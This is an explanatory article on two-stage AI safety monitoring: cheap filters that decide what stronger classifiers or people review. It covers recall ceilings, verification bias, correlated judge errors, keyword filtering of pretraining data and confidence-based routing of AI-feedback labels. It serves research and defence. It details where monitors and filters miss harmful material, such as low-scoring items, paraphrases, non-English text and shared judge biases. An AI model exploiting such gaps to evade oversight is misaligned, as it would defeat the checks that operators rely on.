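# When a cheap first filter decides what stronger AI overseers see

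## How a first-stage filter limits what a stronger reviewer can catch

Companies that build and run AI systems have to check large numbers of training documents, conversations between people and the finished model, and commands that a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software largely on its own) is about to execute. Only a small part of this material is harmful, but no company employs enough people to read all of it, so software does most of the checking. Much of this software works in two stages. A cheap filter reads every item, and a more accurate but more expensive reviewer reads only the items the filter sends on. The reviewer may be a larger classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), a general-purpose language model or a person.

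The reviewer's accuracy matters only for the items the filter sends it. If the filter wrongly clears a harmful item, that item never reaches the reviewer or appears in its records. An operator can therefore have an excellent reviewer, with records that show excellent performance, and still miss many harmful items.

### The design, its cost and its origin

The cheap filter is the *first stage* and the accurate reviewer is the *second stage*. The first stage usually scores each item and *escalates* those above a set *threshold*, which means sending them to the second stage. The rest are *passed items*, which go into the training set or back to the user without further review. A *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful item that a stage treats as harmless. A false positive is a harmless item that a stage flags. *Recall*, also called sensitivity or the detection rate, is the share of all harmful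 items that a stage, or the whole system, catches. The *base rate* is the share of items that are harmful before any filtering, and it is tiny in most of these settings.

Cost is the reason for having two stages at all. Putting a second language model on every interaction could double the bill if that model is as capable as the one it watches, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A smaller watcher is still expensive: Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, put the overhead at about 25% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku screens for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They write the cost of a two-stage system as

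total cost = cost of stage one + *f* × cost of stage two,

where *f* is the fraction of harmless items that the first stage escalates (harmful ones are too rare to affect the bill). Their cheapest first stage is an *activation probe*, a very small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, and they give it an illustrative cost of 0.1% of the main model's. If such a probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that costs 25%, the total comes to about 1.5%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a drop of that order in practice, from 23.7% of added compute to roughly 1%.

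The formula also counts the first stage's compute in full, because that stage runs on everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade whose first stage was a third the size of its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the total compute. Anyone who wants to reduce that total will start with the first stage, and a filter that uses less compute is often, though not always, weaker.

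Viola and Jones (2001) used this design to find faces in photographs, in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. A face detector has to check every position and scale in an image. That produces around 50,000 small windows, and a few dozen at most contain a face. Their first classifier made two crude brightness comparisons, took about 60 processor instructions, and rejected more than half of the windows. Another 37 stages followed, each slightly more complex, and a window rejected at any stage was not examined again. The detector ran about 15 times faster than a version of a leading earlier system.

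Viola and Jones judged their early filter mainly by its false-negative rate. Their companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, set each stage the goal of extremely high detection with a modest number of false positives, rather than low overall error. They could tune for this because they had validation images with known faces, and they lowered the first threshold until the filter kept every face. The operator of a chat service has no such labels for the harmful conversations in last month's traffic, so the operator has to tune on invented or deliberately provoked examples and hope that the real ones look similar.

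### Why system recall cannot exceed first-stage recall

Consider the harmful items only. Let *r*₁ be the share of them that the first stage escalates, and let *r*₂ be the share of those escalated harmful items that the second stage catches. The system catches a harmful item only if both things happen, so

system recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂.

Since *r*₂ is at most 1, system recall is at most *r*₁. No improvement to the second stage can change this.

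In a longer account of the face detector, Viola and Jones give the same product for any number of stages, and they define each stage's rate "on the examples that get through to it". If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the whole cascade keeps about 90%. When *r*₂ is likewise measured on escalated items, the formula is exact and assumes nothing about how the two stages are related. But people often know the second stage's recall only from testing it alone, and multiplying by that figure assumes that the stages err independently on harmful items. Writers on medical testing routinely assume independence, and *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives two reasons: the assumption keeps the mathematics simple, and manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

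In an invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage escalates 55,000 exchanges, including 90 of the harmful ones, and the second stage catches 81 of those 90.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 90 (81 caught, 9 cleared) | 54,910 | 55,000 |
| Passed | 10 | 944,990 | 945,000 |
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

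Suppose that someone now goes back over the 55,000 escalated exchanges with great care. They find 90 harmful ones, see that the second stage caught 81, and report a recall of 90%. The true figure for the system is 81%. Nine harmful exchanges reached the second stage, which cleared them, and ten never reached it at all. A perfect second stage would recover the nine and bring the system to 90%, and there it would stop. (Even the flattering 90% takes work to obtain. Without the careful re-reading, the log shows 81 catches and nothing to compare them with.)

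Medicine calls this error verification bias. The usual example is prostate cancer screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level of prostate-specific antigen exceeds some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* notes that this leaves little information on how many men below the threshold have cancer. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, studies overestimate a test's sensitivity when only the people who test positive get the definitive examination.

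### Residual miss rate and elusion rate

Two rates describe the ten harmful exchanges the second stage never saw, and people often confuse them. The *residual miss rate* is the share of all harmful items that the first stage passes, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. It equals one minus first-stage recall. The *elusion rate*, a term from legal document review, is the share of passed items that are harmful, here 10 out of 945,000, or 1 in 94,500. Both rates have the same numerator, but the first is 9,450 times the second.

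An elusion rate of 1 in 94,500 sounds superb, but almost any filter can produce a small number here, because harmful items were rare to begin with. A first stage that escalated 55,000 exchanges at random would pass about 94 or 95 of the 100 harmful ones. That is a useless filter, and its elusion rate would be 1 in 10,000, which is simply the base rate. The two measures are related as follows:

elusion rate = base rate × residual miss rate ÷ share of items passed.

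If harmful traffic halves next month, the elusion rate also halves, even though the filter still misses the same share of harmful traffic. Interpreting an elusion rate therefore requires knowing the base rate.

The share of passed items that are harmful has the practical advantage that reviewers can estimate it directly from an *audit sample*, a set of passed items they choose for careful review. But when that share is 1 in 94,500, the sample must be enormous to give a usefully narrow confidence interval. To calculate the residual miss rate, reviewers also need a count of the harmful items among the escalated ones.

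### Lower thresholds and additional filters

The obvious remedy is to lower the first-stage threshold, which is much easier when the filter escalates exchanges than when it blocks them. If the first stage in the example blocked whatever it flagged, it would refuse about one harmless exchange in eighteen, and few users would put up with that. Because it only escalates flagged exchanges, users notice at most a short delay. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues give this as the reason a fairly weak model that uses little compute can serve as the first stage. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets.

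Escalating more items gives the second stage more to read, with diminishing returns, because the harmful items still missing have low scores and so do enormous numbers of harmless ones. Suppose that doubling the escalated pile to 110,000 brings in five of the ten missing exchanges. The second stage then reads 55,000 more items to catch four or five more harmful ones, assuming its 90% recall holds up on these less obvious cases, which it may not. It will also wrongly flag some of the extra harmless items. If the second stage is a person who needs a minute per exchange, the additional reading takes more than 900 hours. That may be worthwhile for catching requests that could lead to mass casualties, but it clearly isn't for catching rude language.

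Some systems add a second, higher threshold to the first stage. In the version Kramár and colleagues describe, the filter's verdict is final for items with very high or very low scores, and only the uncertain middle goes to the language model. The language model then has fewer high-scoring items to read, and the filter can catch harmful ones that the model would have wrongly cleared, but the system still misses harmful items that score below the lower threshold.

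Sending the second classifier the requests that the first did not flag removes the ceiling on recall. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) compares this "screening" policy, which accepts a flag from either classifier, with a "confirmation" policy, which escalates what the first classifier flags and requires both to agree. In one test, screening raised recall from 88% to 92%, but it sent 58% of requests to the second classifier, even though the first had flagged 42% of the test pool. In the million-exchange example, where the first classifier flags only 5.5% of the traffic, screening would send on the other 94.5% and lose most of the saving that justified two stages.

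A more affordable way to raise the ceiling is to run several cheap filters in parallel and escalate any item that at least one of them flags. Suppose the operator in the example adds a second filter that catches 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges on its own. If its errors are independent of the existing filter's, it should catch about eight of the ten that the existing filter misses, raising first-stage recall from 90% to 98%. But if each filter flags 5.5% of harmless traffic, again independently, the two together flag about 10.7%, which nearly doubles the second stage's workload. Ideally, the filters would miss different harmful items but wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

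### When the stages make the same mistakes

That jump to 98% depended on independent errors. If the 80 exchanges that the new filter catches all lie among the 90 that the old one catches already, first-stage recall stays at 90% and the operator has bought nothing. Veterinary researchers have a formula that covers the cases in between. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, on tests for a disease of sheep, gives the combined recall of two tests, when a positive on either is enough, as

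1 − [(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) + *c*],

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the tests' separate recalls and *c* is a covariance, positive when the tests tend to miss the same cases. With *c* at zero the example gives 98%, and with complete overlap *c* is 0.08 and the result falls back to 90%. What matters in a new filter, then, is its recall on the items that the present filter misses. One that catches only 30% of harmful items overall, but six of the missing ten, is worth more than one that catches 80% and none of the ten.

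Errors shared between the first and second stages do a different kind of damage, because the second stage exists largely to remove the first's false positives and can't do so if the same harmless inputs fool it. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) work through an example in which a crude scorer flags successful attacks on a model. The scorer catches 90% of real successes but also flags 30% of failures, so if 5% of attacks succeed, only 14% of the attacks it flags are real successes. Adding a judge with independent errors, 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate raises that figure to 57%, though recall falls, as it usually does with a second stage, to 76.5% (90% × 85%). If the judge instead repeats the scorer's mistakes, the figure stays at 14%. Noumi and colleagues say that this tends to happen when both are the same model with different prompts.

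When an item needs a flag from both stages, system recall is the product of the stages' separate recalls plus their covariance, so stages that tend to catch the same harmful items give a higher system recall than independence would predict. System recall still can't exceed first-stage recall, and the second stage's recall on escalated items overstates its recall on all harmful items. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that, with positive dependence, the second test's sensitivity rises among the first test's positives and falls among its negatives. The second stage that caught 81 of the 90 escalated exchanges might catch only two of the ten that the first stage passed. An operator who used it to audit all the passed traffic would then count 83 harmful exchanges, 81 of them escalated, and estimate first-stage recall at about 98% when it is really 90%.

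Shared errors are very common among language models that act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared three leading models from three companies on judging which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Neither experiment involved spotting harmful traffic, so the exact figures don't carry over to a monitoring system, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model from another supplier will make independent errors.

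Using classifiers that read different inputs may help more. Cunningham and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared scores on attacks. The scores of a probe, which reads a model's internal activations, tracked a text classifier's scores less closely than two text classifiers' scores tracked each other. Using models of different sizes may also help more. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), a pairing roughly like a strong second stage and a cheap first stage. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and if a first stage misses a third of the harmful items, the system can catch at most 67% of them, however independent the two stages' errors are.

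## Filtering training data: keyword lists that decide what a classifier reads

A keyword list takes less computing power than any other first stage in use. It needs only a program that searches text for strings, not a model, so a developer can run it over a whole *pretraining* corpus, the hundreds of millions of documents from which a language model first learns. Developers filter this material in the hope that a model can't pass on what it never learned. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute tried this on biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describes the filter in enough detail for outsiders to check the reasoning, whereas most commercial developers reveal little about theirs.

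The filter's first stage compared every document with a list of blocked terms and approved any document that contained fewer than two. Of about 410 million pretraining documents, it approved 91.58%, or about 375 million, which went into the training set without further review. The one-stage version of the filter discarded the other 34.5 million, while the two-stage version sent them to ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier, which removed some and restored the rest.

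### How the researchers built the two stages

Both stages came from one collection of scientific papers. The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark includes multiple-choice biology questions about knowledge that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. Its makers also released 24,453 papers containing this "proxy" knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues took 15,231 of the proxy papers and had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out scientific keywords unlikely to appear in general text. They then asked Llama to confirm that each keyword, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk, and dropped terms too common in the general biology papers. That left 6,178 terms, some narrow ("filoviruses") and some very broad ("bioinformatics").

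The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them proxy documents. They worried that a classifier trained on scientific papers would do badly on web pages, so they added versions of the papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web pages labelled by Llama 3.3. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 and removed a whole document if even one chunk was flagged. At that threshold, the two stages together removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase of training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

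### What the 98% recall figure covers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on documents they had held back. On papers and rewritten papers, its recall (the share of proxy documents it flagged) was 98.02% and its precision (the share of flagged documents that were proxy documents) was 58.28%. When they added the web pages, recall was 98.21% and precision fell to 44.02%. They don't report recall or precision for ModernBERT, but Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, quote the list's 98% and 44% as the performance of a "hazardous biology classifier".

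The web pages in that test could not have revealed a miss, because the researchers had collected them from documents that the list had already escalated. The first test set held 9,782 proxy documents, and the list missed 1.98% of them, or about 194. The second set added 1,027 documents, all from the web, and the list missed 1.79% of the larger total, which is again about 194. The list therefore caught every added page. Recall rose slightly only because of how the researchers chose those pages, which is the same verification bias as in prostate screening.

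The remaining test documents were easy for a keyword list to catch. They came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the keywords, and the model that turned papers into lectures was instructed to keep all technical terminology. The 98% is therefore a fair estimate of recall on biomedical papers and similar documents. Nobody has published an estimate for the 375 million web documents that the list approved.

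### Documents that a word list cannot flag

The keyword filter will miss some documents however well the researchers choose the words. They asked Llama for terms that are rare in general text, so a paraphrase in plain language may contain none of them. The terms are in English, so a document in another language can match only on names and abbreviations that the two languages share. The terms also come from modern papers, so an old medical text that writes "consumption" for tuberculosis or "grippe" for influenza will not match the current names. A document with only one blocked term also passes, however detailed it is. ModernBERT might well recognise some of these documents if the keyword filter sent them to it.

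Keyword lists can also miss short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional French sentences in English web pages. A paragraph of hazardous biology in a long, otherwise harmless document may likewise teach a model something, and that paragraph could contain fewer than two listed terms. Rathi and Radford's filter works on tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. In their tests, which used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, it removed as much medical ability as document filtering did, with less damage to the model's ability in biology, a neighbouring subject.

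It's worth asking how much the word list saves. Running ModernBERT on the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the list escalated took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the language model. If the other documents are of similar length, running it on everything would have taken about 2.6%. That is a real expense, but it's small beside the cost of training, and it would have removed the ceiling that the list puts on recall. (The classifier might do badly on documents the list approves, since all the web pages it learned from were ones the list had escalated.)

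Escalating documents with a single blocked term would take less compute. The training results offer some support for this change. In *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account on EleutherAI's blog, the researchers write that they were surprised how little harm came from discarding around 10% of the data, and that they now see too little filtering as a more common concern than too much.

### What filtering did to the trained models

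To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and worked instructions, a phase called annealing. For the models trained on filtered data, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining data so that every model trained on the same amount.

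The researchers then tested the models on WMDP's biology questions in two ways. For the multiple-choice test, they kept 868 questions after dropping those that other models could answer from the options alone. In the "cloze" test, the model did not see the options together, and the option it rated most probable counted as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on either test.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
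|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| List only | List only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| List only | List and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| List and classifier | List only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

Every filter lowered hazardous knowledge, and none changed general ability much, measured as the average of four standard tests. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the one-stage filter suppresses slightly more hazardous knowledge, while the two-stage filter preserves slightly more of everything else. This is expected, because the second-stage classifier only puts documents back. But the differences are too small to rank the filters confidently. The filter in the last row of the table removed more documents than the one above it, yet its model scored 1.5 points higher on the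 868 multiple-choice questions, where each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The comparison also could not have shown whether the word list's misses did any harm. All four filtered models trained on the documents the list had approved and differed only in what happened to the suspect ones, so any harm from those misses would appear in all four rows.

The benefit of filtering was clearest when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. They *fine-tuned* the models, or trained them further on a narrow set of texts, for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the WMDP proxy papers. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. This protection failed quickly under the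 same fine-tuning. It failed even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

Filtering gave little protection when the hazardous information was in the prompt. When given a paper's abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered model, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up what filtering had removed from its training data.

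### From a low score to few missed documents

Since filtering pushed WMDP scores close to chance, O'Brien and colleagues infer that their filters had "sufficiently high recall". They did not measure how well the filters worked on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have taken a great deal of work.

Shilov and colleagues directly tested what happens when a filter misses some of the text it should remove. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep the Spanish out, and they controlled exactly how much of it the filter missed. Even a small amount noticeably improved the model's Spanish. If hazardous biology behaves the same way, any text that the filter misses should noticeably raise the model's scores on that subject.

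But biology is probably different, because a missed paper on one virus may not help with a question about another, whereas every Spanish story teaches the same language. The WMDP test is also imprecise for models this weak. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze test. On multiple choice, the best filtered model kept half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. That half might come from test-taking tricks, knowledge of ordinary biology or missed documents, and these can't be separated using the score alone.

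The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many misses can hide behind a low score. Llama labelled about 11% of the escalated web pages it read as proxy documents. If those pages were typical, the 34.5 million escalated documents included about 3.9 million proxy documents. (ModernBERT with its threshold at 0.5 gives a similar number.) Now suppose, generously, that the list's 98% recall holds on the open web. It would then have missed about 80,000 proxy documents, more than three times as many as in the whole WMDP proxy collection. The models that trained on them still scored near chance on the cloze test. A low score is thus compatible with tens of thousands of misses, and quite possibly with many more, since the fine-tuned models took in 305 million tokens of the most relevant papers available and still scored below the unfiltered one. (Fine-tuning at the end is not the same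 as meeting a document during pretraining, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

The score measures the combined effect of the documents the filter missed, and documents vary greatly in how much a model learns from them. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment that fine-tuned models on the 80,000 removed documents that ModernBERT scored highest. Per token, these raised WMDP scores less than the proxy papers did. A few very informative documents that get past a filter could therefore raise the score more than a great many weak ones.

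A low score is decent evidence about the effect on this particular model, which is arguably what matters to someone deciding whether to release it. It's much weaker evidence for someone who wants to reuse the filter on a larger model, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford's results are partly reassuring. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective with size. Their largest model trained on token-filtered data was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. But the filtered models still got better at medicine with scale, though more slowly than unfiltered ones. Labelling errors also made filtering less effective, although lowering the threshold made up for much of this when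 the model had enough training computation.

The direct way to learn how many documents the list missed is to read a random sample of the ones it approved, as lawyers do to estimate an elusion rate.

### Anthropic's classifiers, alone and in a chain

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran into similar problems without using a word list as a gate. They tried six kinds of classifier for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions about what to flag, took the most compute, and a search for the names of dangerous things took the least. The other four were a small fine-tuned language model, a simple word-pair classifier and two methods that flag a document if a model familiar with weapons material finds it unusually predictable.

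Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they made some by having Claude answer harmful questions from WMDP and harmless science questions from another benchmark. Sonnet scored highest on these, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they ran the small model on everything instead. They then tried two ways of adding a second classifier to it.

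One filter chained the small model and Sonnet in two steps. It did worse than the small model alone, although it should have combined the strengths of both. Models trained on the data it kept even scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. If the second stage cleared too many documents, that would explain why filtering had little effect but not why scores rose, which may be noise. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had done well, and that a short written instruction captures harm less well than labelled examples do.

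The other was to run the name search in parallel, so that either method could flag a document. This did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the small model already caught most of what the name search found.

Chen and colleagues settled on the small model alone. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the margin over chance, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. They also read some of the documents that the classifier had flagged and confirmed that these were harmful. This checked the classifier's precision, but finding the harmful documents it missed would have required reading documents that it had let through.

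### How common crude filters are, and what they remove

Few developers describe their filters, so it's hard to know how many rely on word lists. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models. They found that developers used word lists or similar rules for T5, Falcon and Gemma, and classifiers for toxic language for Qwen, OLMo and others. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filtering of harmful content. The survey also found that descriptions have become vaguer over time. A recent example is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the automated filtering of sexual content and personal data in general terms and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

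Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on samples of web text and found that they often disagreed. Of the sentences that a FastText toxicity classifier flagged as harmful, another classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8%. If profanity-check ran first in a two-stage system and passed on only what it flagged, FastText would never receive the other 64%. One filter for general quality discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged as toxic.

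False positives affected some groups more than others. A word list first used for C4, a web corpus, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Many of its most frequent matches were sexual words, and the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed most often were pornographic actors. All the word lists and toxicity classifiers in the study removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, at least among Westerners. A second stage could restore some of these sentences, but only if the first filter flags matches instead of deleting them.

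### Why a missed document is hard to undo

The operator of a chat service who finds a gap in its monitor can lower a threshold today and catch similar exchanges tomorrow, but by the time a developer finds a gap in a training filter, a model has already learned from the missed documents. What it learned from them is spread through its parameters along with everything else, so there is no separate entry to delete. Retraining from scratch would work, but training O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small models took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and a leading commercial model would take vastly more computing. If the developer has released the model's parameters for download, it also can't recall the copies.

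The alternative is *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Rathi and Radford review this work and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, and that current methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues measured the difference between unlearning and data filtering using a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Bringing the model back to its original level took 13 million tokens of biology text after a leading unlearning method, compared with 85 to 92 million after data filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) runs a similar test on protein models, measuring how much computation it takes to restore what filtering removed.

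Some newer methods try to do more than delete documents. *DETER* (2026) describes training that pushes a model away from the unwanted subject during pretraining. The method still depends on a classifier to find the relevant documents, and the ones the classifier misses stay in the ordinary training data. The experiments did not vary the quality of the classifier, so they don't show how many misses the method can tolerate.

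Shilov and colleagues designed their method to work even when some unwanted documents are not labelled. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and let documents labelled as being on that subject change only that part. Once this training is under way, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change the reserved part as well. At the end, the developer sets that part to zero. In the Spanish experiment, the method kept out more of the language than filtering did at every miss rate they tried above zero, but the model's English was somewhat worse. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge. Their largest model had 254 million parameters, about a twenty-seventh the size of the models O'Brien and colleagues trained.

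## AI feedback under a constitution: confident labels that no person checks

Filtering settles which documents a model learns from. Later in training, developers teach the model which of two possible answers is better, and for this they need labelled comparisons by the hundred thousand. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and a *preference model* learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the people with a language model wherever the question was about harm. The model judged answers against a short list of written principles, the "constitution". It labelled 182,831 comparisons, and the method has no step at which a person checks one. (Anthropic has since used constitutions to train misuse classifiers as well.)

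### How a constitution becomes training data

In the first phase, Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful, which will readily answer a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They asked it to criticise its own answer against one principle, then rewrite the answer to fix the problems it found. After four rounds of this for every prompt, they fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

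In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model read both answers along with one principle and picked the less harmful answer. Bai and colleagues kept the probability that the feedback model gave each option, so a label could record a 70–30 preference instead of only the chosen answer. They added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture and used it to train the final assistant.

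People wrote the principles and supplied the helpfulness labels. They also made 8,135 comparisons of various models for harmlessness, and the models trained on AI feedback did better than those trained on human feedback. This is good evidence that most of the labels were sound, but such comparisons can miss a fault that rarely appears in conversation. Bai and colleagues also warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy models that people haven't thoroughly tested and observed.

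### One principle at a time

The researchers wrote 16 principles for critiques and 16 for labels, and drew one at random for each critique or label. If only one critique principle mentions a particular harm, the chance that a prompt's four critiques use it at least once is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%. In the second phase, the feedback model applies any given principle to about one comparison in 16, or about 11,400 in all.

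This matters less than it may seem because many of the principles overlap and cover harm in general, and changing the number of principles had no significant effect on the revised answers' harmlessness scores. The preference model also learns from all the comparisons together, so a principle applied to a few thousand of them can still affect how it scores the rest. The harms most at risk of being missed are those that only one principle mentions and that a general question about harm wouldn't bring up.

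The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one published example, about stealing from a grocery store, the third critique was that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which the answer already did. Even so, the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its labels gave one option a probability close to 100%, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got the best results by forcing these probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. This kept any one label from having too much influence, but it also turned nearly all of them into the same mild preference, so they no longer showed which cases were close. Selecting close cases for human review therefore requires a better measure of doubt.

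### Sending the doubtful labels to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gets that measure from the labels as a group. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers. The researchers train a reward model (another name for a preference model) on those labels, then check how strongly it agrees with each of them. Strong agreement means the label fits the pattern of the others, and the method accepts it. The method reverses the labels that the reward model disagrees with most strongly, and people label the next most doubtful pairs. A new reward model then learns from the accepted labels and the human ones, with each human label counted four times, and the cycle repeats.

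Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, one of assistant conversations and one of summaries, using human labels for 6% of the first and 7% of the second. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs reached 89.6% and 88.0%, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o alone. Language models trained on the resulting labels beat a baseline model in 58.1% and 62.3% of comparisons, while those trained only on human labels beat it in 55.7% and 60.2%.

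These results need some care because a mistake shared by GPT-4o, the reward model and Claude could easily go unnoticed. Xu and colleagues considered many of the human labels in the existing datasets wrong, so they trained a reward model on those labels, reversed the 20–25% that conflicted with its predictions, and treated the result as the truth. The resulting labels therefore already lean towards what a reward model can easily predict. The judge in the final comparisons was also a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

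In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) route each case by the judge's own confidence. A small model judges first, and a stronger model takes over if the small one's confidence is below a threshold. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict and leaves the case for people. To measure confidence, they prompt each model several times with different sets of example judgments and check how much its answers agree.

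The procedure for setting the thresholds uses 500 comparisons labelled by people. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before the upper confidence bound on the rate of disagreement with people exceeds a chosen limit. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement, the system judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of trials. To keep the guarantee, people still have to judge the other 37% of the pairs.

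### What the routing rule leaves behind

Both designs are two-stage filters for catching wrong labels, so they can catch only the errors that the routing rule sends to the second stage. The errors it misses may also be the worst kind for training. Random errors largely cancel out, but if the labeller makes the same mistake in thousands of comparisons, the preference model learns it as a rule, and the language model then learns to satisfy that rule.

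Xu and colleagues' method can find some errors that GPT-4o made with full confidence, because it looks for labels that are inconsistent with the rest. But if GPT-4o consistently prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn the same preference and agree strongly with those labels, so the method will accept them. People check a sample of the accepted labels, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data. For the 161,000 training comparisons in the conversation dataset, that is at most about 160 labels, and a fault affecting 1% of labels would show up once or twice. The check can reveal that GPT-4o has badly misunderstood the task, but probably not a narrower bias.

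Jung and colleagues' guarantee covers the overall rate of disagreement. With an 85% target, up to 15% of the accepted verdicts may disagree with the human majority, and these could all be errors of one kind.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured a bias like this in JEV, an inexpensive commercial judge that returns probabilities and no text. Among verdicts that JEV gave with at least 90% confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was the more elaborately written one, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate.

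### How often AI judges are confidently wrong

Li and colleagues also report how many of its errors each judge made with at least 90% confidence. They used two public sets of answer pairs. RewardBench mostly tests ordinary preferences, and JudgeBench tests harder questions of knowledge, logic, mathematics and code.

| Judge | RewardBench accuracy | Share of errors at 90%+ confidence | JudgeBench accuracy | Share of errors at 90%+ confidence |
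|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 92.5% | 21% | 78.6% | 12% |
| GPT-6 | 92.5% | 41% | 93.1% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 53% | 87.4% | 68% |

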